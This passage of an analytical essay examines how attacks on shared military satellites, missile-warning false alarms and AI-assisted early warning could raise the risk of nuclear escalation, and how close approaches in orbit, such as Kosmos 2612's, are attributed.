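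Russia's 2020 policy allowed nuclear use after an attack on critical sites "disruption of which would undermine nuclear forces response actions". Raju and Wan think this could cover some satellites. Russia's 2014 military doctrine also lists interference with missile-warning systems as a military threat. Russia replaced the 2020 policy in November 2024. The new policy also allows nuclear use against a non-nuclear state that attacks with a nuclear power's support, according to *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026).

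China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, so it has issued no comparable threat. Its conventional forces increasingly depend on satellites to find distant ships, and Burdette expects this ability to become a serious and lasting problem for the United States. Near its own coast, China can fall back on ground radars, aircraft and cables, so in a war over Taiwan it would need satellites less than the United States would. China's nuclear forces also use satellites. *The Role of Space Systems in Nuclear Deterrence* (Raju and Erästö, 2023) surveys satellites with nuclear roles in all three countries, though Raju and Wan note that reliance on them varies.

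These statements are deliberately vague, because a government that named the satellites it would go to war over might invite attacks on the rest. But the vagueness also means that an attacker can misjudge which attacks would lead to war. SIPRI points out that no clear rule of international law forbids attacks on satellites that support nuclear missions.

### Whether the victim can tell what the attack means

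When an attack stops a satellite from sending data, the victim cannot tell from the loss alone why the attacker targeted it. Raju and Wan write that how dangerous an attack looks would depend partly on how important the satellite is, whether the attacker destroyed it or only interfered with it, whether the victim can identify the attacker, and what else is happening at the time. Wan adds that such attacks have almost no precedents, so attacker and victim may judge the same act differently. Ministries within one government may also disagree.

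The claim that a victim cannot tell the difference is too strong. If conventional missiles hit air bases minutes after the satellites go blind, the purpose is fairly obvious. The victim can also look for other signs of a nuclear attack, such as missile submarines leaving port in unusual numbers. A more defensible claim is that the victim cannot be sure, and that the possibility of a nuclear strike is serious enough to require precautions. Acton himself thinks that simply teaching officers that such attacks may have conventional aims could reduce the danger.

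Arbatov and colleagues suggest why this teaching might be necessary. They write that politicians and military experts, including those in Russia, underestimate the danger because they firmly believe any escalation would be deliberate. Someone who believes this may also assume that an enemy who hits a warning satellite is trying to weaken the nuclear forces that rely on it.

### From precautions to nuclear use

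Kroenig and Massa mostly criticize the last part of the argument. In their reading, it depends on the idea of "use it or lose it", in which a government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons fires them first. They call this a false dilemma because a frightened government can also negotiate, surrender, fight on with conventional weapons, or protect its nuclear forces by sending submarines to sea and dispersing mobile missiles. A nuclear strike is almost always worse, because an enemy with a second-strike force would retaliate and the government would suffer the attack it feared.

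This is a strong objection to the idea that a leader would calmly choose nuclear war after losing some satellites. But several of the listed alternatives are the steps to expect if Acton is right. Sending submarines to sea, putting bombers on alert and moving missile launchers out of their bases all protect a nuclear force, but an enemy would also expect to see these steps before a nuclear attack. Kroenig and Massa accept that alerts, or giving lower commanders authority to launch, might raise the risk of an accident, and say this may deserve further study.

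Their historical evidence is that nuclear powers have used and threatened weapons with both nuclear and conventional roles for decades, including in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, without nuclear escalation. A more recent case also supports them. In June 2025 Ukraine sent 117 drones against airfields across Russia, and Wan reports that they disabled an estimated 10 to 13 nuclear-capable bombers. Some Russian military bloggers called for a nuclear response, but the government did not. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, though, so Russia had no reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike to follow. In none of these cases did one nuclear power blind another's warning satellites.

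A reader can doubt every step of the argument and still worry about the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a war between two major powers there is a 30 per cent chance that one attacks the other's warning satellites, a 20 per cent chance that the victim then suspects a nuclear strike and puts its forces on alert, and a 10 per cent chance that the alerts end in nuclear use. The chance of nuclear war by this route is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006, or about one in 170. If the chance of the last step is 1 per cent instead of 10, the result is about one in 1,700.

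### A war over Taiwan

Suppose that China has invaded Taiwan and the invasion is going badly. Chinese missiles with conventional warheads are attacking American bases in Japan and Guam, and American warning satellites are helping the defenders intercept them. China blinds the satellites that cover the western Pacific, using spacecraft it placed near them in peacetime. The same satellites, which are in geostationary orbit, also watch the nuclear missile silos in China's interior.

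| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What it knows | It blinded the satellites to help its conventional missiles. It has given no order to prepare a nuclear strike. | The satellites have stopped working. Ground radars still work but would detect a missile later in its flight. |
| What it does not know | Whether Washington understands the limited aim | Whether more attacks will follow, and whether China is preparing its nuclear missiles |
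| A reassuring inference | American alerts are precautions | China wants its conventional missiles to get through |
| An alarming inference | American alerts are preparation for a nuclear strike | China wants to hide a nuclear launch |

Washington can act on the alarming inference without believing it. It puts bombers on alert and sends more missile submarines to sea. To stop further attacks in space, it also bombs Chinese satellite-tracking radars, some of which are part of China's nuclear warning system. China loses part of its own warning system just as American nuclear forces become more active. It takes warheads out of storage and moves mobile launchers into the countryside, and American satellites photograph them. Each of these steps is a reasonable precaution but may push the other side towards its first-strike threshold.

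The most dangerous moment in this scenario is probably the American attack on the radars, not the earlier Chinese attack on the satellites. Advisers in Washington could point out that a Chinese nuclear first strike would make little sense, because China could not hope to destroy the American submarines at sea. Chinese leaders would have less reason to be confident that no first strike was coming, because their nuclear force is smaller and they have long feared an American disarming strike.

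China's response would depend partly on its launch policy. Kroenig and Massa wrote in 2021 that China did not routinely give warheads to its operational units and had no robust early-warning system, so it was not set up to fire quickly. Acton thought in 2019 that China might be moving towards launch under attack, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, and that it was more likely to adopt this policy during a crisis than permanently. A country with such a policy relies on its warning system, and losing that system could make leaders fear that they must fire soon or not at all.

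The war could escalate even if American leaders understand why China attacked, so a phone call explaining the attack would not remove the danger. The blinded satellites also help defend American cities against nuclear missiles. If American leaders think the war may turn nuclear later, they may want to destroy Chinese nuclear missiles while they can still detect and intercept any that survive. Attacking an opponent's weapons to limit retaliation is known as counterforce, and the period in which it still seems worthwhile is called a damage-limitation window.

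### What AI adds

AI can make shared satellites more useful in a conventional war, and therefore more attractive targets. A satellite that only warns of missile launches helps missile defence crews. If software can also combine its data with data from radars and drones, locate the launcher and recommend an aircraft to strike it within minutes, the satellite helps with attack as well as defence, so an enemy gains more by blinding it. Acton argued in 2019, without reference to AI, that making warning technology more useful in conventional operations raises the risk of incidental attacks.

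The United States is building a network, CJADC2, to connect the sensors and weapons of all its armed services. Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice* that the modernisation of American nuclear command and control must fit in with this network and with a mix of government and commercial satellites. Such links could give nuclear commanders more routes for their messages, but they would also involve more nuclear systems in conventional fighting. There is no public measure of how much battle software already depends on data from warning satellites.

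The usual safeguard, human oversight of nuclear decisions, does little to reduce this risk. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that a human would stay "in the loop" for all actions critical to nuclear decisions. But the added risk comes from conventional software, which may work perfectly and play no part in nuclear decisions. A targeting program can make a satellite worth attacking even if the program's designers never considered nuclear war.

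AI could also reduce the incentive to attack satellites, if it lets weapons find targets and share information without help from space. Burdette notes that advances in autonomy are making drones less vulnerable to disruption, whereas some earlier models needed a person to control them through a satellite link. He also suggests that networks of drones could relay messages if satellites failed. The incentive to attack satellites therefore depends largely on whether militaries use AI to process satellite data centrally or to let weapons operate without that data, and they are likely to do both.

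### Whether hundreds of small satellites solve the problem

One reply to Acton is that entanglement matters only while an essential job depends on a few satellites. If hundreds of small ones share the work, an enemy gains little by destroying several, and the victim has no reason to panic. According to Raju and Wan, the Pentagon took this approach in its 2022 defence strategy, which sought resilience through spare capacity and satellites in lower orbits. This would leave fewer high-value targets.

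Simple arithmetic shows how much numbers can help. Let *N* be the number of satellites in a network, *f* the fraction it needs in order to work, *a* the number an enemy destroys each day and *b* the number the owner replaces each day. If *a* is greater than *b*, the network fails after

*t* = *N*(1 − *f*) / (*a* − *b*) days.

If the owner replaces satellites as fast as the enemy destroys them, the network keeps working. SpaceX had 6,866 satellites in 2024, and Burdette calculates that China would need almost two years to destroy them all at a rate of ten a day. By comparison, the United States aimed for six to ten intercepts a week during the Cold War. Burdette also estimates that a Chinese anti-satellite missile might cost $5 million to $11 million, while a SpaceX communications satellite costs roughly $2 million to $5.5 million including launch, so the attacker could spend more than the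 defender.

The networks that matter most for nuclear warning are much smaller. Burdette's firm figures for American launches budgeted up to 2026 include 95 missile-tracking satellites. An attacker destroying ten a day would eliminate them all in under ten days. If the network needs at least 60 per cent of its satellites to function, it would fail in about four days. By Burdette's estimate, 95 missiles would cost about $0.5 billion to $1 billion. A major power could afford that, though nobody outside China knows how many such missiles China has.

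An attack that takes four days is still far better than one that takes a few minutes, because the owner would see the damage accumulate and have time to ask what the attacker wanted, instead of losing its view of a whole region at once. This is the best argument that large constellations improve crisis stability. It applies only to functions that have moved to them, so a constellation in low orbit does not protect a few geostationary satellites whose work it cannot yet do. Having many satellites also gives little protection against a cyber attack on software they all share, or against the loss of the ground stations that control them.

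A large constellation can increase entanglement. If one network carries battlefield messages, tracks conventional missiles and warns of nuclear attack, any attack on it affects all three. Each attack would do less harm to nuclear command and control, but attacks might be more frequent, because an enemy could easily persuade itself that a few satellites out of several hundred do not matter.

The effect also depends on how much the attacker relies on space. The United States and China both rely heavily on satellites, so debris or radiation in low orbit would harm both. Russia depends on them less. In Ukraine, its forces have often used ground radios, conventional artillery and missiles programmed before launch. A country in that position has less to lose, and if missiles and jammers cannot stop a constellation, it may come to see a nuclear explosion in orbit as the only option. This would be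 a desperate choice, and Raju and Grego judge that even deploying such a weapon would be highly escalatory. Burdette sees little evidence that China is seriously considering one, and cites research suggesting that it increasingly prefers limited and selective attacks. The American allegations about a Russian weapon are more worrying, because the constellations that protect American forces against ordinary attack may also have given Russia a reason to want one.

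## Missile warning and false alarms

Missile warning systems sometimes report an attack that isn't happening, so they can raise the risk of nuclear war even when nobody attacks their satellites. Officers have caught every such error so far, usually because a second source of information contradicted the first. AI tools might catch errors sooner, but they might also add new ones or make people less willing to doubt what is on the screen.

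### From a rocket's heat to a leader's decision

The most detailed public account of American missile warning is an instruction that US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, issued in 2011. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a redacted copy. The instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. The command may have replaced it since, but Hayes thinks the basic design still applies.

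Detection begins with infrared satellites, which must distinguish a rocket's heat from solar glare, the aurora and other background sources. A ground station in Colorado combines the data, and operators there decide whether to release a report.

Discrimination means separating threats from tests, space launches and missiles aimed elsewhere. Computers estimate a missile's type and direction from the track of the burning rocket. When the engines stop, the heat fades, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain have to find the warheads as they rise over the horizon. Strategic Command calls this use of two kinds of sensor "dual phenomenology". It works because the things that cause false alarms in an infrared sensor, such as sunlight, do not cause them in a radar.

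During notification, the result goes to the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, who judges whether North America is under attack. Advisers then brief the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons.

For a missile fired at the United States from a silo in Russia or China, the rough timings are:

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | An infrared satellite detects the rocket once it is above any cloud |
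| 1–3 | Software and operators classify the launch and send a first report |
| 3–5 | The engines burn out |
| 3–10 | Commanders confer and alert the president |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the warheads |
| About 30 | The warheads land |

A missile launched from a submarine near the coast might land in 10 to 15 minutes. A president who wants to fire silo-based missiles before they are destroyed must leave time for the order to reach the crews, and so may have less than ten minutes to decide. This deadline does not apply if the president is willing to retaliate later with submarines.

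Making the system more sensitive increases the number of false reports. The instruction states that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". Commanders tolerate more false reports of short-range missiles in regional wars in order to get warnings faster. The instruction requires "unambiguous" information about a nuclear attack, however, an expectation that Hayes calls "often misleading if not delusional".

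In peacetime, operators in the regional warning system must take two separate actions to release a report, such as pressing a button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one, which makes an accidental report more likely just when it would do the most harm.

### Four false alarms

The best-known false alarms had quite different causes:

| Date | What the crews saw | Cause | What stopped it |
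|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, United States | A massive Soviet attack | Data from an exercise had got into the live computers | Satellite and radar sites had detected nothing |
| 3 June 1980, United States | Missiles in numbers that kept changing | A faulty computer chip | The numbers made no sense, and the sensors had detected nothing |
| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Five American missiles | Sunlight reflecting off clouds | The duty officer judged the alarm false |
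| 25 January 1995, Russia | A rocket resembling a submarine-launched missile | A scientific rocket from Norway | Radar tracking showed that it was not heading for Russia |

Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in 1983, had the least help in judging whether an alarm was real. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, the system rated the alarm at its highest confidence level, and procedure required him to report it immediately. He told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than the five missiles the system reported. In 1995, Norway announced a rocket launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crew, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin. Experts still disagree about how dangerous that episode was.

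Each of the three tasks has failed at least once. Detection failed in 1983, when satellites mistook sunlight for rockets. Discrimination failed in 1995, when the crew detected a rocket but misidentified it. In 1979 and 1980, the sensors worked but the computers linking them to commanders failed, so more accurate sensors would not have helped.

In hindsight, AI could have helped with all four. A classifier trained on reflections might have rejected the sunlight, and fault-detection software might have flagged the erratic numbers. But the crews were unfamiliar with each cause at the time, so engineers might not have included it in the training data.

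### How likely an alarm is to be real

Real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one alarm-like event in 10,000 is a real attack, and that a classifier catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless events. Out of a million events, 100 are attacks, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless events. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms (99 of 1,099) are therefore real.

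A second sensor with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first's, would confirm 98 of the 99 detected attacks but only one of the 1,000 false alarms. About 99 per cent of the alarms raised by both sensors would therefore be real. However, requiring both sensors to agree would mean missing two attacks in 100 instead of one.

If the two sensors share the same software error, the second repeats every mistake of the first and adds nothing, so the figure stays at 9 per cent. Even a little overlap does a lot of damage:

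| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that a common cause also triggers in the second | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 49% |
| All | 9% |

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of other events, its alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 (99 divided by 0.1). If one event in 100 is a real attack, perhaps because a war has already started, an alarm raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:1, so it is real about 91 per cent of the time. If only one event in a million is an attack, a single alarm is real 0.1 per cent of the time, and simultaneous alarms from two independent sensors are real only about 50 per cent of the time.

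Nobody knows how likely a large nuclear attack is before an alarm sounds, because no country has ever launched one. A frightened leader may start with a higher estimate than a calm one, so the two could receive the same alarm, reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

### Where AI could make warning surer

Current early-warning software is mostly conventional. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write that it uses written rules to identify a launch and its path, then passes the result to people for checking. They count this as AI, but it is fixed automation. They also describe Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture.

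The case for adding AI is that it could analyse more data and better recognise harmless events. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. Interviewees frequently mentioned more reliable warning as a possible benefit.

In the earlier example, if better software cut the rate of wrongly flagged events from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, the chance that a single alarm is real would rise from 9 to about 50 per cent. Raising the share of attacks caught from 99 to 99.9 per cent would hardly change that chance. AI would therefore help most by recognising false alarms caused by sunlight, space launches and broken equipment.

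Engineers can measure progress on this because harmless events are plentiful. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missile launches during a quiet shift at the Colorado ground station, and hundreds can occur in a day during a regional war. But for a large nuclear attack, as for attacks in orbit, engineers would have to rely on simulated data. One of NTI's interviewees urged great care in creating and validating such data, and Shaw and colleagues propose standards for it. Software can learn from real launches what one missile looks like, but not what hundreds would look like while the attacker was also jamming radars and blinding satellites, so no government can check the 99 per cent figure in the example.

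Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that AI could also give leaders longer to think by recognizing a launch faster. The gain would probably be small, since classifying a launch takes only a minute or two. Most of the wait is for the warheads to rise above the radar's horizon, which software cannot speed up. Satellites that can track missiles after their engines stop could confirm an attack earlier, but that benefit would come from better sensors and would not depend on AI.

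### Shared errors and falsified data

Combining sensors helps only if their errors remain independent. A program that merges infrared and radar data can spot contradictions that a tired operator would miss, but it also creates a single point of failure, as the warning computers did in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Officers recognized those alarms as false because they could check directly with the sensor sites. A commander who sees only the merged data and one confidence score cannot do that.

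Shaw and colleagues suggest a "multi-model rule", under which several AI models would vote on whether an attack is happening. This would protect against a fault in one model, but less so against errors in the data they all receive, because three models given the same strange reflection may all classify it as a missile. Models trained on the same simulated attacks may also miss the same kinds of attack. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis summary, recommends training the models on different data and never feeding one model's output to another. That would make voting more useful, but a radar is a better check on an infrared satellite than a second model using the same infrared data.

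An enemy could also cause errors deliberately by spoofing the sensors or by data poisoning, which means tampering with the examples that software learns from. For instance, it could poison a warning classifier's training data so that the classifier ignores a certain heat pattern, then build missiles that produce that pattern. Horowitz lists both spoofing and data poisoning as risks of AI in early warning.

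A major power would more plausibly try to hide a real attack than fake one, because it has little to gain from convincing a nuclear-armed rival that missiles are coming. A third party that wanted two rivals to fight might prefer a false alarm. Shaw and colleagues describe another possibility, in which an enemy uses faked messages and corrupted data to make a president doubt a genuine warning, or doubt that the country's own forces will obey.

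An enemy would find it hard to fake an attack convincingly if it had to deceive satellites and radars separately, but easier if it could compromise the software that merges their data. Shaw and colleagues suggest using cryptographic records to prove which data a model was trained on. These records could expose later tampering, but not data that were false to begin with.

### Whether people would catch the mistake

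The usual answer to all these problems is human checking, which worked in 1983. But automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could undermine it. Two experiments suggest how strong this bias might be.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the advice was deliberately wrong.

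The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when it had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way, while the public's rate was almost the same in both cases.

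Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, but they did not test this. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI was much more familiar. They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate distrust of AI, because the number of trials suggests that they include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

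Tao's experiment was closer to Petrov's situation. In it, 113 people faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators and decide whether to launch a nuclear first strike. Some participants also saw a risk assessment, supposedly from an AI. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended striking.

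| Group | Launched in the last crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had made an obvious mistake in one of them | 9.1% |

The effect is large, but the groups were small. The percentages correspond to 3 people out of 34, 11 out of 35 and 4 out of 44. About two-thirds of participants reported no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so the result may partly reflect trust in any adviser with a good record. It may also be reasonable to trust a source that has been right all four times.

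The result for the third group is the most useful because it suggests an easy remedy. People who see the software fail during training may check it more carefully later. The failure has to be realistic, since an operator who has seen the system only in demonstrations has no reason to expect one.

Neither experiment is much evidence of how a president would respond. Cadets resemble future operators, who would see many launches and could learn how the software behaves. A president might face one serious alarm in a lifetime and would have no time to examine the raw data. People might be more careful when the stakes are real than in a survey, but stress and years of trouble-free use might make them less careful. Kahn and colleagues also tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they overlook a real danger because the software has raised no alarm.

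People can also trust computers too little. When the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected that information. Horowitz expects military users to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after accidents, and finally about as much as it deserves. He notes that a little excess distrust could be useful in missile warning. This makes sense for a country with a secure second-strike force, because it could still retaliate after doubting a real warning for ten minutes but could not recall missiles fired because of a false one.

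### The argument over AI in warning

Writers in the recent American debate mostly agree that a human should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They disagree about how much AI should shape what that person sees and how quickly the change is coming.

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in using it for planning, intelligence and office work. Some nuclear projects continue, for example in cybersecurity. Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities and risks. They welcome the November 2024 statement in which China and the United States agreed that humans must control nuclear weapons, but regard it as only a first step.

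Mishra and Reiner see more momentum toward using AI. They note that the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review did not mention AI directly, whereas Strategic Command said in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate" human decisions. Both accounts can be true, since AI can be a low priority today while ambitions for it grow.

Horowitz thinks the danger depends mainly on how secure a country feels. A government confident that its nuclear forces would survive an attack can leave warning to humans, even if they are slower, while one that fears a disarming strike may accept unreliable automation to save time. He gives North Korea and possibly Pakistan as examples of countries that might be tempted. If he is right, American promises of human control matter less than whether Russia and China believe their own forces are safe. He also notes that militaries have good reasons to be careful, because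 they want weapons that work and leaders dislike losing control of them.

Shaw and colleagues are more optimistic about the technology but less satisfied with the usual safeguard of keeping a human in the loop. They report a concern among NTI's advisers that this safeguard may be necessary but not sufficient if AI makes the information reaching that human unreliable. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* raises the same concern and adds that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for judgement. Tao goes furthest and calls for a temporary ban on using "black box" AI, whose reasoning nobody can inspect, in nuclear decision support, including high-level early warning.

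Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, also rejects giving the launch decision to a computer. He wants AI to be one of several sources of advice on how an enemy would react to different American actions, and argues that it would be irresponsible not to use models that predict those reactions better than people do. He does not discuss missile warning, but his proposal faces the same difficulty, because it is hard to establish that a model predicts better when there has been no nuclear war between major powers to learn from.

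The base-rate example suggests that AI is better suited to some missile-warning tasks than to others. AI that filters out harmless events and finds faulty equipment could reduce false alarms, and engineers can test it on real data. AI that merges all the evidence into a single probability of nuclear attack is much harder to test, and it weakens the independence that makes a second sensor valuable.

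### When a warning satellite goes silent

Warning software must also deal with missing data, such as when a satellite stops transmitting in a crisis. Software that assumes a fault would let an enemy blind the satellites without raising an alarm, while software that assumes an attack could raise a false alarm over any broken component.

The software's estimate of the chance of an attack can depend heavily on which explanations it considers, as another illustrative calculation shows. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear strike is imminent, that an enemy preparing one would blind a particular satellite half the time, and that an ordinary fault would disable the satellite in 0.1 per cent of similar periods. If the software considers only these two explanations, the loss of the satellite raises its estimate of the chance of a strike from 1 to about 83 per cent.

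But the enemy may want to blind the satellite for a conventional battle, as Acton warned. If there is a 5 per cent chance of such an attack when no nuclear strike is coming, losing the satellite raises the chance of a nuclear strike to only about 9 per cent. A program that ignored this possibility would greatly overestimate the chance of a nuclear strike, even if its sensors and arithmetic were perfect.

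Losing contact with two satellites at once is stronger evidence of an attack than losing contact with one, though a solar storm, a faulty software update or a power failure at a ground station could also be the cause. The safest design would therefore report the loss of contact with its cause unknown, and keep it separate from any report of missiles. The display should also distinguish between "no missiles detected" and "no data", because a program that fills the gap with a guess could show an area it cannot observe as free of missiles.

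The 2011 instruction keeps some of these judgements separate. It sets ratings for how much of the threat area the sensors cover, with green for at least 75 per cent and red for less than 25. It assigns the assessment of missile attacks on North America to NORAD, and of attacks on American spacecraft to Strategic Command. Regional warning units must also report any outage longer than two minutes, along with its cause and the expected time of repair. In a crisis they may be unable to give the cause, because finding out why a satellite has failed can take days.

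## Telling an attack in orbit from an accident or an inspection

When a satellite stops working, or a foreign spacecraft moves close to it, its owner needs to know what happened, who was responsible and what they intended. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not help with the others. In October 2026 a Russian military satellite flew to within a kilometre of a commercial satellite registered in the United States. Public tracking data are good enough to show that the Russian craft made the approach, but they don't show why it did.

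### Why satellites go silent

Owners can rarely send anything to look at a failed satellite, so engineers depend on the readings it transmits. If the satellite goes silent, those stop too. Ören (2025), in *Rethinking strategic stability in space through technologically dynamic deterrence model*, points out that a degraded satellite may have suffered a malfunction, a natural event such as solar radiation, or a hostile act. Each cause can leave traces, but they may not settle the matter:

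| Cause | What else the owner might notice | Why doubt may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Debris | New fragments on radar, a sudden spin | Many dangerous pieces are too small to track |
| Solar storm | Trouble on other satellites at the same time | Some designs fail in a storm and others do not |
| Internal fault | Odd readings beforehand | Some parts fail without warning |
| Jamming | Noise in the receiver, and service that later returns | Faulty equipment can produce similar noise |
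| Cyber attack | Strange commands or logins on the ground | An intruder may erase the records |

Finding the cause can take months. In April 2010 the communications satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to commands around the time of a solar storm and drifted along the geostationary belt until its owner regained control in December. In March 2021 a Chinese weather satellite, Yunhai 1-02, shed fragments. The cause became public in August, when the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell noticed an entry in the American catalogue showing that debris from a Russian rocket launched in 1996 had hit the satellite.

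Tracking can narrow down the possible causes of a satellite's failure. If radar records show that no spacecraft came near it beforehand, the owner can rule out a robotic arm or a ramming attack from orbit, but not a laser, a jammer or a hacker.

### A Russian satellite beside an American one

Identifying who carried out a close approach is much easier, because a satellite follows a predictable path until it fires its engine. Buitrago Montenegro (2026), in *Analysis of the Cosmos 2612*, used this predictability to study the October encounter between Kosmos 2612, a Russian satellite that had been in orbit since April, and ICEYE-X36, a radar-imaging satellite that Ukraine's military has reportedly used.

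| Date in 2026 | What Kosmos 2612 did |
|---|---|
| 15–16 May | Tilted its orbit to match that of ICEYE-X36 |
| 30 September | Climbed about 47 km, which changed its position relative to ICEYE-X36 |
| 10–12 October | Came back down and settled about 454 km behind |
| 15–16 October | Closed to less than 5 km |
| 16–18 October | Stayed within 5 km for 41 hours, including almost 15 hours within 1 km |
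| 18–20 October | Withdrew to about 480 km |

To test whether the orbits had drifted together, Buitrago Montenegro calculated where both satellites would have gone if neither had fired its engine. Projected from their orbits three or five days before the closest approach, the satellites would have been about 340 km apart. He then left out the manoeuvres of one satellite at a time. Leaving out those of ICEYE-X36 made almost no difference, but leaving out those of Kosmos 2612 produced a mismatch at least 29 times the normal error in every case where drift could not explain the approach. He changed two of his decision rules after a first run failed to assign responsibility, which weakens the test a little, but the difference between the two results is so large that it is hard to doubt that Kosmos 2612's manoeuvres caused the approach.

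The distance is less certain. The calculated minimum was 39 metres, but public orbital data are so imprecise that Buitrago Montenegro can only say it was below 790 metres. Press estimates ranged from about 26 to 500 metres. The difference matters for judging the threat, because a craft 26 metres away is almost close enough to grab its target, while one 500 metres away is better placed to photograph it or listen to its signals. Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026) includes a picture by the imaging company Vantor of the two satellites just over a kilometre apart.

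Orbital data do not show whether a satellite's owner agreed to an approach, since an agreed approach could follow exactly the same path. ICEYE-X36 hardly manoeuvred, but its operators may have been unaware of the approaching satellite, unable to avoid it or willing to let it come close. The United States accused Russia of approaching deliberately, according to *‘The West can’t stop me’* (Livingstone, 2026). An expert quoted in *Russian satellite plays 'cat-and-mouse' with a commercial US spacecraft* (Wall, 2026) thought Russia was "demonstrating military prowess" in a way that Ukraine could not answer. Russia may also have wanted to inspect the satellite, eavesdrop on it or rehearse an attack.

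Russia took five months and used a good deal of fuel to reach a satellite with links to its wartime enemy, so the approach cannot have been an accident, and a friendly purpose is very unlikely. But on 17 October nobody outside Russia could tell whether the craft would leave without doing harm.

### Three other close approaches

In 2024 five Chinese satellites manoeuvred around one another in low orbit. Albon (2025) reports in *China demonstrated ‘satellite dogfighting,’ Space Force general says* that commercial trackers observed the manoeuvres. General Michael Guetlein, then the Space Force's second-ranking officer, described the satellites as moving "in synchronicity and in control". A spokesperson identified three as Shiyan-24Cs and two as Shijian-605s, which probably collect signals. Albon's report includes no Chinese explanation of the manoeuvres.

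All five satellites in what Guetlein called "dogfighting" were Chinese, and there is no public evidence that any of them threatened a foreign one. The observations show skill in flying satellites close together, which is as useful for inspecting or refuelling a satellite as for attacking one. Guetlein's claim that China was practising tactics is plausible, though he made it in a speech warning that the American lead in space was shrinking. An American exercise in June 2026, Victus Haze, was closer to a dogfight. According to Jonathan's Space Report (2026), McDowell's newsletter, one satellite was to inspect another that was trying to evade it.

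In the second case, an American satellite moved close to Skynet 5A, a British military communications satellite in geostationary orbit, from 4 to 12 September 2025. Janssen (2025), writing on a mailing list for amateur satellite watchers, identified the American craft as USA 271, one of a group of satellites built to inspect others. The RAF's *Sky is No Longer the Limit for UK-US Military Operations* describes the approach as a check that Skynet 5A was working properly.

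The official account did not mention a Chinese satellite, Shiyan 12-01. *US, China arm for space warfare* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, cites tracking by the company Slingshot that put the satellite about 83 km beneath the pair during the operation. Three experts with military backgrounds thought the operation was meant as a signal to Beijing. Neither London nor Washington would comment on the Chinese satellite. China's foreign ministry said it did not know the details of the operation and had no information on Shiyan 12-01. Xinhua has described the satellite as surveying the space environment.

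It is still unclear whether the allies chose the moment because the Chinese satellite was passing. According to Oxford (2025), *U.S. and U.K. execute joint satellite maneuver in milestone space operation*, the American description stressed that the partners could operate at a time and place of their choosing, and the American commander spoke of "a credible deterrent". Both statements are consistent with a signal, but commanders usually say such things about joint exercises. If it was a signal, leaving out its main point was odd, because Chinese analysts then had to guess the meaning from orbital data, as outsiders did with Kosmos 2612.

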